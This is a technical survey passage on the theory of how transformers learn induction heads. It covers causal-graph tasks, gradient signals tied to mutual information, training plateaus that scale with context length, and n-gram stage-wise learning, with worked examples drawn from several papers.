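The graph fixes which tokens affect each other, and a transition matrix π fixes how. Its entry π(s′ | s) is the probability that a position holds token s′ if its parent holds token s. Each π has a stationary distribution μ, which gives the long-run frequency of every token in a chain that follows π. The recipe for one sequence and its target is:

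1. Draw a new matrix π from a fixed distribution over matrices, called the prior.
2. Fill positions 1 to T − 1 in order. At a root, draw the token from μ. Elsewhere, draw it from the row of π that belongs to the parent's token.
3. Draw the last token uniformly from the alphabet, then draw the target from the row of π that belongs to the last token.

Because π changes with every sequence, the network cannot memorize it and has to estimate it from the sequence. The estimate depends on which positions are linked, and the weights can store those links because the graph never changes.

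Two familiar tasks are special cases. If every parent is the previous position, the sequence is a Markov chain, and an ordinary induction head solves the task. If the parent of each even position is the odd position just before it, the sequence is a list of input–output pairs, as in many experiments on in-context learning.

### The circuit that solves it

Nichani and colleagues first give weights that solve the task, in what they call Construction 1. Only three blocks are nonzero:

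- In the first merged attention matrix, the position–position block is a large number β₁ times the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if j is the parent of i, and 0 otherwise.
- In the second merged attention matrix, the block that compares the current token with the token the first head copied is a large number β₂ times the identity matrix.
- In the output matrix, the block for the token that the second head copied is the identity matrix.

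With these weights, each position with a parent attends to that parent and appends its token. A root's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. In the second layer, the last position attends to all positions whose parent has the same token as the last position. The network outputs the average of the tokens at those positions.

Suppose that position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Position 6 is the last one. For the sequence A B B A C B, the second head computes these scores:

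| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | B | A | C | B |
| Parent | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |
| What the first head appends | A | A | A | B | B | average of all six tokens |
| Score from position 6, divided by β₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

When β₂ is large, positions 4 and 5 share nearly all the attention, and the network gives A and C a probability of ½ each. An ordinary induction head would instead attend to the tokens right after an earlier B and predict B or A.

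In general, the output approaches the empirical transition frequency

π̂(s′ | s) = (number of links from an s to an s′) / (number of links from an s)

where s is the last token. This estimate approaches π(s′ | s) as the number of links grows. Roots near the start can add false matches. Position 1, for example, can attend only to itself, so it counts as a match whenever it holds the last token. In a long sequence, this makes little difference.

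### A model with two trainable matrices

For the proof, Nichani and colleagues keep the output matrix and all the zero blocks fixed, and train only the two remaining attention blocks. Call them A₁, which has T rows and columns, and A₂, which has S. If X holds the one-hot tokens as rows and x is the last token's one-hot vector, the whole network reduces to

R₁ = softmax(mask(A₁))

output = Xᵀ softmax(R₁ X A₂ᵀ x)

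With 10 tokens and 20 positions, the full disentangled transformer has 5,700 weights. The reduced model uses 310, of which 100 are in A₂ and 210 are the unmasked weights in A₁.

The first attention pattern, R₁, no longer depends on the tokens, so the first layer applies the same pattern to every sequence. This suits a task where all sequences share the same causal graph.

Training minimizes the population loss, a cross-entropy between the predicted and the true probabilities. The network gives zero probability to any token that does not occur in the sequence, which would make the loss infinite, so Nichani and colleagues add a small constant to each prediction inside the logarithm.

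At the start, A₁ is zero and A₂ is β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is a very small positive number. Stage 1 trains only A₁, and stage 2 trains only A₂. If β₀ were zero, the second head would attend equally to all positions regardless of what the first head had copied, so A₁ would receive no gradient.

### Why the gradient singles out the parent

Let s be the last token and let zᵢ be the share of its attention that position i gives to copies of s in the first layer:

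zᵢ = sum over j of Rᵢⱼ · 1[sⱼ = s]

Here Rᵢⱼ is an entry of R₁, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second head's scores are β₀zᵢ. Since β₀ is tiny, its softmax is almost uniform and we can replace it by a linear approximation. The attention on position i is then about 1/T + (β₀/T)(zᵢ − average of z). Adding up the attention on all positions that hold a token s′ gives its predicted probability:

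f(s′) ≈ μ̂(s′) + (β₀/T) · sum over i of (1[sᵢ = s′] − μ̂(s′)) zᵢ

where μ̂(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the sequence. Before training, the network therefore predicts little more than how common each token is. Raising Rᵢⱼ changes this prediction only if position j holds s, and it favors whatever token position i holds.

The loss contains the term −π(s′ | s) log f(s′), so its gradient weights each change in f(s′) by π(s′ | s)/f(s′), which is about π(s′ | s)/μ(s′) in a long sequence. Averaging over sequences and over the S possible last tokens, we find that gradient descent pushes Rᵢⱼ upward with a strength of β₀/(ST) times

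gᵢⱼ = E[ sum over s and s′ of (π(s′ | s) / μ(s′)) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1

where E averages over the prior. The ratio π(s′ | s)/μ(s′) measures how much more common s′ is after a parent s than it is overall. The signal gᵢⱼ averages this ratio over the pairs of tokens that actually occur at positions j and i. If the two positions are independent, the ratio averages to 1 and the signal is 0.

If j is the parent of i, then P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) = μ(s)π(s′ | s), and the signal becomes

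E[ sum over s and s′ of μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′) ] − 1

This is the χ²-mutual information between the two tokens, averaged over the prior. For any two variables Y and Z, it is

I(Y; Z) = (sum over y and z of P(y, z)² / (P(y)P(z))) − 1

which is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise.

If j is some other earlier position, the signal is not itself a mutual information. But since ab ≤ ½a² + ½b² for any two numbers, it cannot exceed the average of two of them:

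gᵢⱼ ≤ ½ I(sᵢ; parent of sᵢ) + ½ I(sᵢ; sⱼ)

By the data processing inequality, if W affects Z only through Y, then W has at most as much mutual information with Z as Y has. In a graph with one parent per position, every connection between position i and an earlier position runs through the parent of i, including connections to siblings. So I(sᵢ; sⱼ) is at most I(sᵢ; parent of sᵢ), and the parent's signal is at least as large as any other. Under the theorem's assumptions, each additional link multiplies the information by at most 1 − γ, for a positive constant γ, so the parent's signal exceeds any other by at least γ³/(2S).

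The mask also lets a position attend to itself, and this case needs a separate argument because nothing is more informative about a token than the token itself. For j = i, the formula gives the expected sum of the S repeat probabilities π(s | s), minus 1. Nichani and colleagues assume that every entry of π averages 1/S over the prior, so the expected sum is 1 and the signal is exactly 0.

### A two-state example

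Suppose the alphabet is A and B, and the causal graph is a chain in which each token's parent is the token before it. In half of the sequences, a token differs from its parent with probability 0.1, and in the other half with probability 0.9. A and B are equally common in both halves, so μ is ½ for each letter.

When the flip probability is 0.1, the ratio π(s′ | s)/μ(s′) is 1.8 for equal tokens and 0.2 for different ones. A token equals its parent 90% of the time, so the parent's signal is 0.9 · 1.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 − 1 = 0.64. It equals its grandparent 82% of the time, so the grandparent's signal is 0.82 · 1.8 + 0.18 · 0.2 − 1 ≈ 0.51.

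When the flip probability is 0.9, the ratios swap. The parent's signal is 0.64 again, since most tokens now differ from their parents. But two flips in a row cancel, so a token still equals its grandparent 82% of the time, and the grandparent's signal is 0.82 · 0.2 + 0.18 · 1.8 − 1 ≈ −0.51.

| Position attended to | Signal if flips have probability 0.1 | Signal if flips have probability 0.9 | Average signal | χ²-mutual information |
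|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The parent has the largest average signal, as the proof requires. The signal does not rank the other positions by mutual information, because the grandparent is more informative than the great-grandparent but has no signal. The gradient therefore equals a mutual information only for the parent, but this is enough to find the graph.

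The example also shows why the prior has to be balanced. If every sequence had a flip probability of 0.1, the signal for a token attending to itself would be 0.80, higher than the 0.64 for attending to its parent. The network would learn to match the last token with other copies of it and predict a repeat. This shortcut would be sensible because the next token would repeat the last one 90% of the time.

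The signal acts on the scores in A₁ through the softmax. In each step, the score of position j in row i changes in proportion to

Rᵢⱼ · (gᵢⱼ − average of the signals in row i, weighted by attention)

At position 4 of the chain, each of the four candidates starts with an attention weight of ¼, and the average signal is 0.26. The scores of the parent and the great-grandparent both rise at first, while the other two fall. As attention moves to the parent, the average climbs toward 0.64. Once the average passes 0.41, the great-grandparent's score falls too. At a root, all signals are zero, so attention stays nearly uniform.

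Gradient descent thus ends up doing the same thing as the Chow–Liu algorithm, a statistical method published in 1968 that finds the best tree for a set of variables by comparing mutual information between pairs. When the order of the variables is known, the algorithm reduces to linking each variable to the earlier one that is most informative about it.

### The second stage and the two theorems

After stage 1, zᵢ is close to 1 where the parent holds the last token and close to 0 at all other positions with a parent. Stage 2 only has to make the second head respond more strongly to this difference. The prior is symmetric across tokens, so every gradient step raises the diagonal entries of A₂ by the same amount and lowers all the others by the same amount. Training this S × S matrix therefore amounts to increasing one number, β. Nichani and colleagues show that β grows until it is roughly proportional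 to the logarithm of the sequence length.

Their assumptions, for some constant γ > 0, are:

- Every entry of π is larger than γ/S.
- The rows of π differ enough from μ that a child carries information about its parent. Precisely, the squared distances between the rows and μ add up to at least γ²/S.
- Relabeling the tokens does not change the prior, and every entry of π averages 1/S.
- At least a fraction γ of the positions have a parent.

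The two-state example satisfies the conditions on π for any γ below 0.2. The theorem covers the graph of input–output pairs, except when each input has one fixed output, because the first condition excludes rules where some entries of π are zero.

The result also depends on an effective sequence length, T_eff, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any connected part of the graph. In a chain, T_eff equals T. If position 1 were the parent of all the others, T_eff would be about 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The tokens at positions 2 to T − 1 would then all come from the first token's row of π, so no method could learn the other rows from the sequence.

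Theorem 1 states that if T_eff is large enough, there are learning rates and stage lengths for which training leads each position that has a parent to put at least 1 − O(1/T) of its first-layer attention on that parent. With these settings, the loss also comes within about log T / T_eff^(cγ) of its lowest possible value, where c is a constant.

These rates are slow. The proof's final bound has c = 1/24, so with γ = 0.2 the exponent is 1/120. Ignoring constants and logarithms, sequences would have to be 2¹²⁰ times as long to halve the bound. The bound on the length of stage 1 is also large. For a chain, the learning rate times the number of steps grows at least as fast as T^3.5 log T, so it increases more than 3,000-fold when sequences are ten times as long. Theorem 1 therefore describes what the network learns in the limit of long sequences, but it does not predict how well or how fast a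 real network learns.

Theorem 2 covers transition matrices unlike those in training. If every entry of the matrix is at least γ/S, then with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence, all of the trained network's predicted probabilities are within about log T / T_eff^(cγ) of the true ones. The network has learned how to estimate transition matrices, so it doesn't need to have seen similar ones. But the graph must be the same as in training, because R₁ stores it.

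### What fully trained models learned

In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of the two-layer disentangled transformer together throughout. The models had one head per layer, a 10-token vocabulary and 20 positions, and all weights started at zero. For each of the three graphs tested (a chain, a list of pairs and a random graph), the position–position block of the first layer came to resemble the adjacency matrix, the other two blocks of Construction 1 approached the identity, and the remaining weights stayed small.

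These runs fall outside the range where the theorem is informative. The sequences were short, and their transition matrices were nearly deterministic, with many entries close to zero, which made γ tiny. Training worked anyway, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

For a quantitative test, they trained models on 20 random graphs with 20 positions and an alphabet of 3 tokens. Each position was a root with probability ½ and otherwise had a random earlier position as its parent. The average attention to the true parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would have given about 0.14. The graph also appeared in the average attention pattern of an additive transformer with MLPs.

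### Where the proof uses the concatenated stream

Much of the proof depends on restrictions other than concatenation:

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| First-layer scores depend only on positions | Separate coordinates for token and position, and fixed zeros in the blocks that involve tokens |
| The second head compares the last token with each parent's token | Separate coordinates for the first head's copy |
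| A match scores 1 and a mismatch 0 | One-hot tokens |
| The formula for gᵢⱼ | Fixed blocks, and an almost uniform second layer, which stage 1 guarantees by holding A₂ at its tiny starting value |
| The parent has the largest signal | The task: one parent per position and a balanced prior |
| A₂ grows along a single direction | A finished first layer, which the two stages guarantee, and the symmetry between tokens |

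With the unused blocks fixed at zero, the reduced model contains no residual stream. By the padding identity, a wide additive transformer with the same fixed weights reduces to the same two-matrix formula, so the proof applies to it unchanged. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't show that concatenation helps a network learn. Nor does it show that the unused blocks would stay small if they were trained, and the only evidence for that comes from the experiments. Theorem 3 doesn't fill this gap because it doesn't cover training.

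Training the two matrices in separate stages is also a restriction. If they trained together, β could grow while R₁ was still almost uniform, and the linear approximation behind gᵢⱼ would become less accurate before the first layer had learned the graph.

### Several parents

Nichani and colleagues also consider graphs in which each position has either no parents or exactly k, and the next token depends on all k. An n-gram model, where each token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it, is one example. Here, the target has its own parents, which can be anywhere in the sequence.

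The paper's Construction 2 uses k heads in the first layer. Head ℓ copies the ℓ-th parent of each position, except at the last position, where it copies the ℓ-th parent of the target. The second layer compares each position's copies with those at the last position, head by head, so a position's score is β₂ times the number of parents that match. When β₂ is large, only positions where all k parents match receive attention. The last position always matches itself, which adds one false example to the average.

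Separate coordinates matter more here than in the single-parent case, because if the heads added their copies to the same coordinates, the parents A, B would look the same as B, A.

When positions have several parents, a construction is known but convergence has not been proved, because the heads start out interchangeable. Two heads with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and copy the same mixture of parents. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues made the heads differ by using small random starting weights, and trained with the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. Each head learned a different parent on all three graphs tested, two with two parents per position and one with three. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), a concurrent study, also reports that attention-only transformers with three heads per layer reach the optimal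 predictions for 3-grams when trained with Adam.

### Proofs that relax the restrictions

Later papers remove these restrictions one or two at a time. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for several parents that are always the same distances back, as in an n-gram model. It also drops the requirement that the last token be uniformly random. Its disentangled transformer has one first-layer head for each distance in a window, and each head scores positions by distance alone. A feed-forward layer with normalization then learns which set of heads to use, and the second attention layer attends to positions where all the selected tokens match.

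The feed-forward layer selects the set with the largest value of a modified χ²-mutual information. Ordinary mutual information never falls when we add another token to the set, so it could not rule out sets with unnecessary tokens. Chen and colleagues multiply the information by the probability of the particular history. This penalizes larger sets, because longer histories recur less often in a limited context. The network may therefore leave out a true parent that carries little information.

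This proof trains the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer and finally the second, although the paper reports similar results from training everything together. It also avoids most of the symmetry problem by assuming that each head starts out weighted toward its own distance. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry, but for two or more heads, their condition works out to each head giving more than 98% of its attention to its own distance before training starts. The proof therefore explains how the network selects among heads that already have different roles, but not how they would acquire those roles from small random differences.

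*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows any graph with K parents per position and starts all heads at zero. If every head maximized the ordinary mutual information between a position and the one it attends to, all K heads would attend to the same parent, a failure the paper calls head collapse. The paper therefore gives each head its own objective. Head ℓ scores a pair of positions by how well their joint distribution fits the relation between a child and its ℓ-th parent, averaged over the other parents. If these K relations all differ, the objectives favor different parents. The paper proves that gradient ascent then finds the correct parents in polynomial time when the measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

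The drawback is that the network no longer learns from next-token prediction. Its objective is a sum of attention weights, each multiplied by an information score that must be estimated before training. Training only moves each head's attention to the position with the highest score, so most of the work of finding the graph happens when the scores are estimated. In the proof of Nichani and colleagues, by contrast, the information scores come from the gradient of an ordinary prediction loss. Cheng and colleagues also use a single attention layer and train only its position–position block.

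Training in stages has remained common. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses a two-stage procedure to prove that a transformer with MLPs and layer normalization learns an induction head for chains where each token depends on the previous one. The procedure trains only one number per position and one attention strength, and it omits layer normalization during the first stage.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study an additive, attention-only transformer whose attention and output matrices change together during training. They prove that if the weights start in a certain small subspace, gradient descent on the population loss never leaves it. With two layers of one head each, this subspace has 28 dimensions. Four come from the first-layer head, which can attend to the same token, an associated token, the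 same position or the previous position. The second layer adds 2 · 2 · 4 = 16, because its query and key can each come from the input or from the first head's copy. The output adds the last 8, because it can use the same token or its associate from any of the four paths through the network. Muşat and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result, with 19 dimensions, for a modified two-layer transformer.

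In a trained model, the weights changed mostly along four of these directions, three of which correspond to the blocks of Construction 1. When the researchers projected the weights back onto the four directions after every step, training proceeded much as it had without the projection. This is direct evidence that fixing the other blocks does little harm, at least when the relevant position is always the previous one.

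The theorem assumes that groups of related tokens appear at random places in a long text, so only relative positions are useful and the result does not cover arbitrary graphs. It also assumes orthonormal embeddings and fixed value matrices that write to mutually orthogonal subspaces, which makes the additive stream behave like a concatenated one. The theorem removes the stages, but it does not prove that training ends at an induction head or that weights starting outside the subspace move toward it.

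## When induction heads form, and why training stalls first

Transformers that learn an induction head often improve very little for a long time, and then their loss drops suddenly. Muşat and colleagues calculate that the time this takes in a two-layer concatenated model grows with the square of the number of examples in the context. They train all the trainable weights together, whereas Nichani and colleagues train one attention layer after the other in their proof. Varre and colleagues study a task where the next token depends on several earlier ones and training stalls more than once. They prove that the gradient almost vanishes at solutions that ignore some of those earlier tokens.

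### The item–label task

In the labeling task of Muşat and colleagues, the network receives N item–label pairs and then a query, which is one of the items again, and has to give its label. Each item aᵢ, label bᵢ and position vector pᵢ has D coordinates, and the input vectors are

item i: [aᵢ, pᵢ]

label i: [bᵢ, M pᵢ]

query: [a_q, 0]

M is a fixed matrix that swaps the first and second halves of a vector. The position vectors of an item and its label are therefore always related in the same way, and the first attention head can learn this relation. The vectors themselves are new in every sequence, so a head cannot learn to attend to a particular place in the list.

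The model has two layers with one head each, so its stream doubles in width twice. The first merged attention matrix has 4D² entries, the second has 16D², and the output matrix has 8D². Together they have 28D² trainable weights, or 28,672 if D is 32. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label vector.

### Why training stays in 19 dimensions

However large D is, training moves these weights through a space of only 19 dimensions. The proof needs three assumptions:

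- All weights start at zero.
- Training follows the gradient of the population loss.
- The data are isotropic. Rotating all items and labels together, or all position vectors together, does not change their distribution.

The proof is by induction over training steps. It assumes that the weights already have the 19-dimensional structure, as they do at zero. If we rotate every item and label by a matrix E and every position vector by a matrix F that commutes with M, the attention scores stay the same because they depend only on inner products, which rotation preserves. The network's output and the correct label both rotate by E, so the loss also stays the same.

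The gradient of each weight block does change. If G is the gradient of a block that compares content with content, where content means an item or a label, it becomes EᵀGE. But the rotated data have the same distribution as the original data, so the expected gradient cannot change. It must therefore satisfy

G = EᵀGE

for every rotation or reflection E. Let E flip the sign of one coordinate. This reverses the sign of all off-diagonal entries in that row and column, so they must be zero. Then let E swap two coordinates. This exchanges two diagonal entries, so they must be equal. G is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and a single number describes the whole block.

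For a block that links content with position, the gradient G must satisfy G = EᵀGF, where E and F can be chosen independently. Choosing E = I and F = −I gives G = −G, so the gradient is zero. The condition is weaker for a block that links position with position, because F has to commute with M. The gradient can then be aI + bM for any numbers a and b.

| Matrix | Content–content blocks | Position–position blocks | Free numbers |
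|---|---|---|---|
| First attention matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Second attention matrix | 4 | 4 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Output matrix | 4 | none | 4 |

The output matrix has no position–position blocks because the output is a label. The gradient has the same structure as the weights, so each training step preserves that structure.

In practice, networks train on random batches, whose gradients only approximate the population gradient. When Muşat and colleagues trained with batches of 512 sequences and D = 16, the weights still showed the predicted blocks for lists of 4, 8 and 16 pairs.

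The one-hot tokens of the disentangled transformer are not isotropic, since rotating a one-hot vector usually gives a vector that is not one-hot. But if the task treats all tokens alike, permuting them still leaves it unchanged. The argument then reduces each token–token block to two numbers, one shared by the diagonal entries and one shared by all the others.

### Three numbers make the induction head

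Only three of the 19 numbers became large in training, and together they form an induction head:

- α, in the first attention matrix, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β, in the second attention matrix, makes the query attend to the label that holds a copy of the same item.
- γ, in the output matrix, passes on the label that the second head found.

Muşat and colleagues tested whether the other 16 numbers help this circuit form by holding them at zero and training only α, β and γ. With 16 pairs and D = 32, the curves looked much the same as before, and the induction head formed slightly earlier. The reduction from 19 numbers to three is therefore an experimental result, which the theorem about timing assumes.

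*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) had already traced in-context learning in a minimal attention-only network to the abrupt formation of an induction head. Its simplified model of the head has three parameters that correspond to α, β and γ, but it sets the attention scores directly. Muşat and colleagues show how gradient descent on the weight matrices produces these parameters.

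### How the N² law arises

Besides training only three numbers from zero, the timing theorem assumes that:

- training is continuous in time, as gradient descent is in the limit of very small steps
- all the input vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, which requires D to be at least 2N
- the query always repeats the last item in the list
- no position can attend to itself.

The assumption that the query repeats the last item matters because an untrained first head copies a little of everything that came before. Under this assumption, only the correct label holds a trace of the repeated item. If the query repeated an earlier item, all later positions would hold traces of it.

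These assumptions make it possible to write the loss as a short formula. In the first layer, the last label gives its own item a weight of

u = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

The second head then has a score of βu for the correct label and 0 for the other 2N − 1 positions. Its attention on the correct label is

w = e^(βu) / (e^(βu) + 2N − 1)

and the loss is

1 − 2γw + γ²(w² + (1 − w)² / (2N − 1))

At the start, w is 1/(2N) because the second head attends equally to all 2N positions. As long as e^α is much smaller than N, the three numbers grow at about these rates:

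dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N

dβ/dt ≈ γe^α/(2N²)

dα/dt ≈ β · dβ/dt

The output layer learns first. Even before training, the second head returns the average of all items and labels, in which the correct label has weight 1/(2N). Passing this average on is slightly better than predicting zero, so the output layer's parameter γ gets a gradient of order 1/N.

The second layer has a weaker signal because uniform attention dilutes it twice. The correct label's copy contains only about 1/(2N) of the matching item, and the second head gives that label only 1/(2N) of its attention, so the gradient of β is of order 1/N². The first layer learns last because attending to the right item helps only if the second head uses the copy, so α barely moves until β has grown.

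Muşat and colleagues say that a number has emerged when it first reaches ½. They prove that the three numbers emerge in the order γ, β, α, with times of Θ(N), Θ(N²) and Θ(N²). Here Θ(N²) means that for large N, the time lies between two constant multiples of N². Solving the approximate equations gives the constants:

| Number | Layer | Proven time | Approximate time for large N |
|---|---|---|---|
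| γ | Output | Θ(N) | 0.69N |
| β | Second attention layer | Θ(N²) | 0.96N² |
| α | First attention layer | Θ(N²) | 1.71N² |

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to emerge. A summary in the paper's appendix swaps the times for α and γ, but the theorem is correct. The two attention layers emerge in the reverse of the order in which Nichani and colleagues train them.

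The threshold of α = ½ is too low to mark when the induction head starts to work. At that point, β is about 1. With 16 pairs, the second head then gives the correct label 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% before training, so the loss has hardly changed.

The N² law still describes the later drop in the loss. The approximate equations imply α ≈ β²/2, so β grows at a rate proportional to e^(β²/2). As each layer improves, it strengthens the signal for the other. For large N, this feedback makes the loss drop at a time of about 2.5N², and the drop takes a time of order N. The plateau therefore lengthens faster with N than the drop does, which makes the drop look more sudden in longer contexts.

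During the plateau, the loss is about 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.97 for 16 pairs. The output layer has learned its part by then, but this has lowered the loss by only 3%.

To check the times, Muşat and colleagues trained the three-number model with D = 256 and different values of N. The measured times grew as predicted. For α and β, they used a threshold of 0.1 instead of ½ to show the gap between the two more clearly.

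### Longer contexts in other models

The exponent of 2 depends on having two attention layers that both start uniform. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) analyzes a model with one attention layer, where the answer depends on a single vector among T. As in the item–label model, the weights that turn the attended vector into an answer begin to learn before attention does. But the plateau grows roughly in proportion to T, not T², because uniform attention dilutes the signal only once. It also grows with the square root of the vectors' dimension.

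Repeating the relevant vector B times shortens the plateau by a factor of about B. This supports Muşat and colleagues' suggestion that clusters of similar items speed up in-context learning by making the context effectively shorter.

In language models trained on ordinary text, longer contexts have the opposite effect on the number of training steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B and the context length C. They found that induction heads form after a number of updates proportional to

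1 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the context therefore reduces the number of updates by about 35%, though the model processes about 30% more tokens in total. The formula fit models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The two results do not directly conflict, because a longer context changes different things in each case. In the item–label task, it adds distractors while the network still makes only one prediction per sequence. In ordinary text, it adds more predictions to learn from and more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier formation to the number of tokens per update, and found that no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The N² law is therefore not a reliable way to predict when a language model will form induction heads.

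### Solutions that use too little context

Training can plateau several times when the next token depends on more than one earlier token, as in an n-gram model. If the sequence ends in A B, a trigram estimate (n = 3) is based on the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of A B. A bigram estimate is based on the tokens that followed every earlier B, and a unigram estimate only on how often each token occurs. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports that transformers trained on Markov chains first make uniform predictions, then use unigram statistics and then switch rapidly to bigrams. When Varre and colleagues trained on 4-grams, the plateaus in the test loss lined up with the losses of the simpler estimates.

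The theorem concerns a simplified two-layer concatenated model. The first layer's attention scores depend only on position, and the second layer outputs only an average of the original tokens. Because the tokens are one-hot, this average is already a list of probabilities, so the model needs no final softmax.

The full n-gram estimate uses much the same circuit as Nichani and colleagues' construction for several parents. Each of n − 1 first-layer heads copies one of the preceding tokens, and the second-layer head attends to positions where all these copies match the last n − 1 tokens of the sequence. For a shorter k-gram estimate, Varre and colleagues switch off the heads that copy tokens k or more places back by setting to zero both their value matrices and the second-layer weights that would compare their outputs.

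### Why the gradient nearly vanishes there

The argument starts from a general formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For any weight θ, it is

E[ sum over s of (p(s) − p*(s | whole sequence)) · ∂ log p(s)/∂θ ]

where p(s) is the model's probability for token s and p* is the true one. The first factor is the error in the prediction, and the second is the effect of the weight on that prediction.

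A k-gram solution makes errors because it ignores relevant tokens. However, in the limit of long sequences and large attention scores, the effect of every weight depends only on the transition probabilities and the last k − 1 tokens. We can then average the true probability over everything earlier in the sequence, which replaces p*(s | whole sequence) with p*(s | last k − 1 tokens). The k-gram estimate converges to this probability, so the gradient goes to zero. A small change to any one weight can only adjust how the model uses the last k − 1 tokens, which it already uses as well as possible.

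To start using another token, the model needs both a head that copies it and second-layer weights that compare the copies. If either the head's output or those weights are zero, changing the other has no effect. Redirecting an active head does not help at first, because its softmax is saturated and small changes in the scores barely move its attention.

For finite sequences, Varre and colleagues give the size of the gradient as a sum of two terms, up to constant factors:

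√c · E‖p̂ − p*‖² + T√c · e^(−c)

Here c is the scale of the attention weights, T is the sequence length, p̂ is the k-gram estimate and p* is the true probability given the last k − 1 tokens. The first term comes from estimating probabilities from a limited sequence, and the second comes from attention to the wrong positions. These solutions are called near-stationary points because the gradient reaches zero only in the limit.

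The paper states that the first term shrinks exponentially with T, but the mean squared error of an estimated frequency normally shrinks only like 1/T. The conclusion still holds, because both terms go to zero if, for example, c grows like 2 log T.

### What happened in training

The theorem shows that these points exist, but not that training reaches them. To test whether it does, Varre and colleagues trained the simplified model on trigrams with five tokens, sequences of length 32 and two first-layer heads. Both heads started with uniform attention. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram estimator. One head then shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss fell to its final level. In a similar run with sequences of length 128, the gradient stayed small on the plateaus and spiked during the jumps between them.

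In the main theorem's solution, the second head is switched off, but at the bigram plateau in this experiment, it duplicated the first. The paper's appendix gives weights for this case and a symmetry argument that the gradient vanishes there too, but no separate proof.

The data do not favor the previous token over the one two places back, but across five random seeds the model never learned the more distant token first. Varre and colleagues suggest this is because the current token is always available in the stream. To match on the previous token, a head has to copy it only at the earlier positions, because the last position can use its own token for the comparison. Matching on the token two places back also requires a copy at the last position.

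*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies how heads that start out alike come to learn different features. It shows that all the time derivatives are zero when some heads have each learned their own feature and the rest still share the first one. It then follows a single head as it leaves the shared feature and learns the next one, which resembles the second head's move in the trigram experiment.

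### Slow slopes and flat points

The item–label plateau slopes gently, with a gradient of about 1/(2N²) for β, so training always leaves it, and we can calculate when. The n-gram plateaus become flat in the limit. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape from them to gradient noise or the curvature of the loss, and their theorem does not give a time for it. The theorem does predict how many plateaus there can be and what the model computes on each, whereas the analysis by Muşat and colleagues covers a task with only one item to match.

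The two results are compatible, since the slope of 1/(2N²) also goes to zero as the context grows. In both models, progress requires changes in two layers, each useful only with the other. The item–label equations explain sudden drops more completely because they include the feedback that speeds up learning, while the n-gram theorem describes the gradient at fixed points and not the path between them.

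### Where the proofs use concatenation

The symmetry argument requires rotating content and position separately. A concatenated stream makes this easy because content and position have different coordinates, and each weight block links one kind of variable to another. If their vectors were added in the same D coordinates, a single weight matrix would act on both, and its parts could not be treated as separate blocks. The lack of value matrices also helps, because copied blocks then rotate exactly as the originals do.

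The n-gram theorem relies on each head writing to its own coordinates. A head that is switched off leaves its block empty, and the second layer has separate weights for that block, so setting both the head's output and those weights to zero does not affect any other head. If two heads wrote to the same coordinates, the second-layer weights that compare one head's output would also respond to the other's. Switching on the second head would then change the prediction immediately, so the argument that neither switching on a head nor making its second-layer weights nonzero has an effect alone would fail.

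Varre and colleagues sketch an extension to transformers that add layer outputs instead of concatenating them, but they keep the outputs separate by having each head write to its own orthogonal subspace. They also add an MLP that computes logarithms, because this version ends with a softmax. They derive the gradient for the new value matrix and leave the remaining calculations to the reader. In their experiments, ordinary attention-only transformers went through similar stages even with learned embeddings, so the plateaus do not depend on concatenation.

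## Circuits that choose or blend prediction rules

The induction heads described so far apply the same rule to every sequence, using the token one place back or whichever positions the causal graph specifies. In ordinary text, the earlier token that matters varies, so a good predictor has to infer from the context which rule applies, or combine several rules that are each only partly reliable. Francesco D'Angelo, Nicolas Flammarion and several coauthors have studied three small versions of this problem. In each, they write the weights of a disentangled transformer by hand, prove what it computes, and compare it with trained disentangled and standard transformers.

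### Finding the lag of a sequence

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo and colleagues generate sequences in which each token depends on the token a fixed number of places back, called the lag. The lag is chosen at random from a short list for each sequence and is not given to the network. All sequences share a transition matrix P, where P(b | a) is the probability of token b when the token at the lag is a. The network can therefore store P in its weights, but it has to infer the lag, which determines the graph, from the context. Nichani and colleagues did the reverse, fixing the graph and using a new matrix for every sequence.

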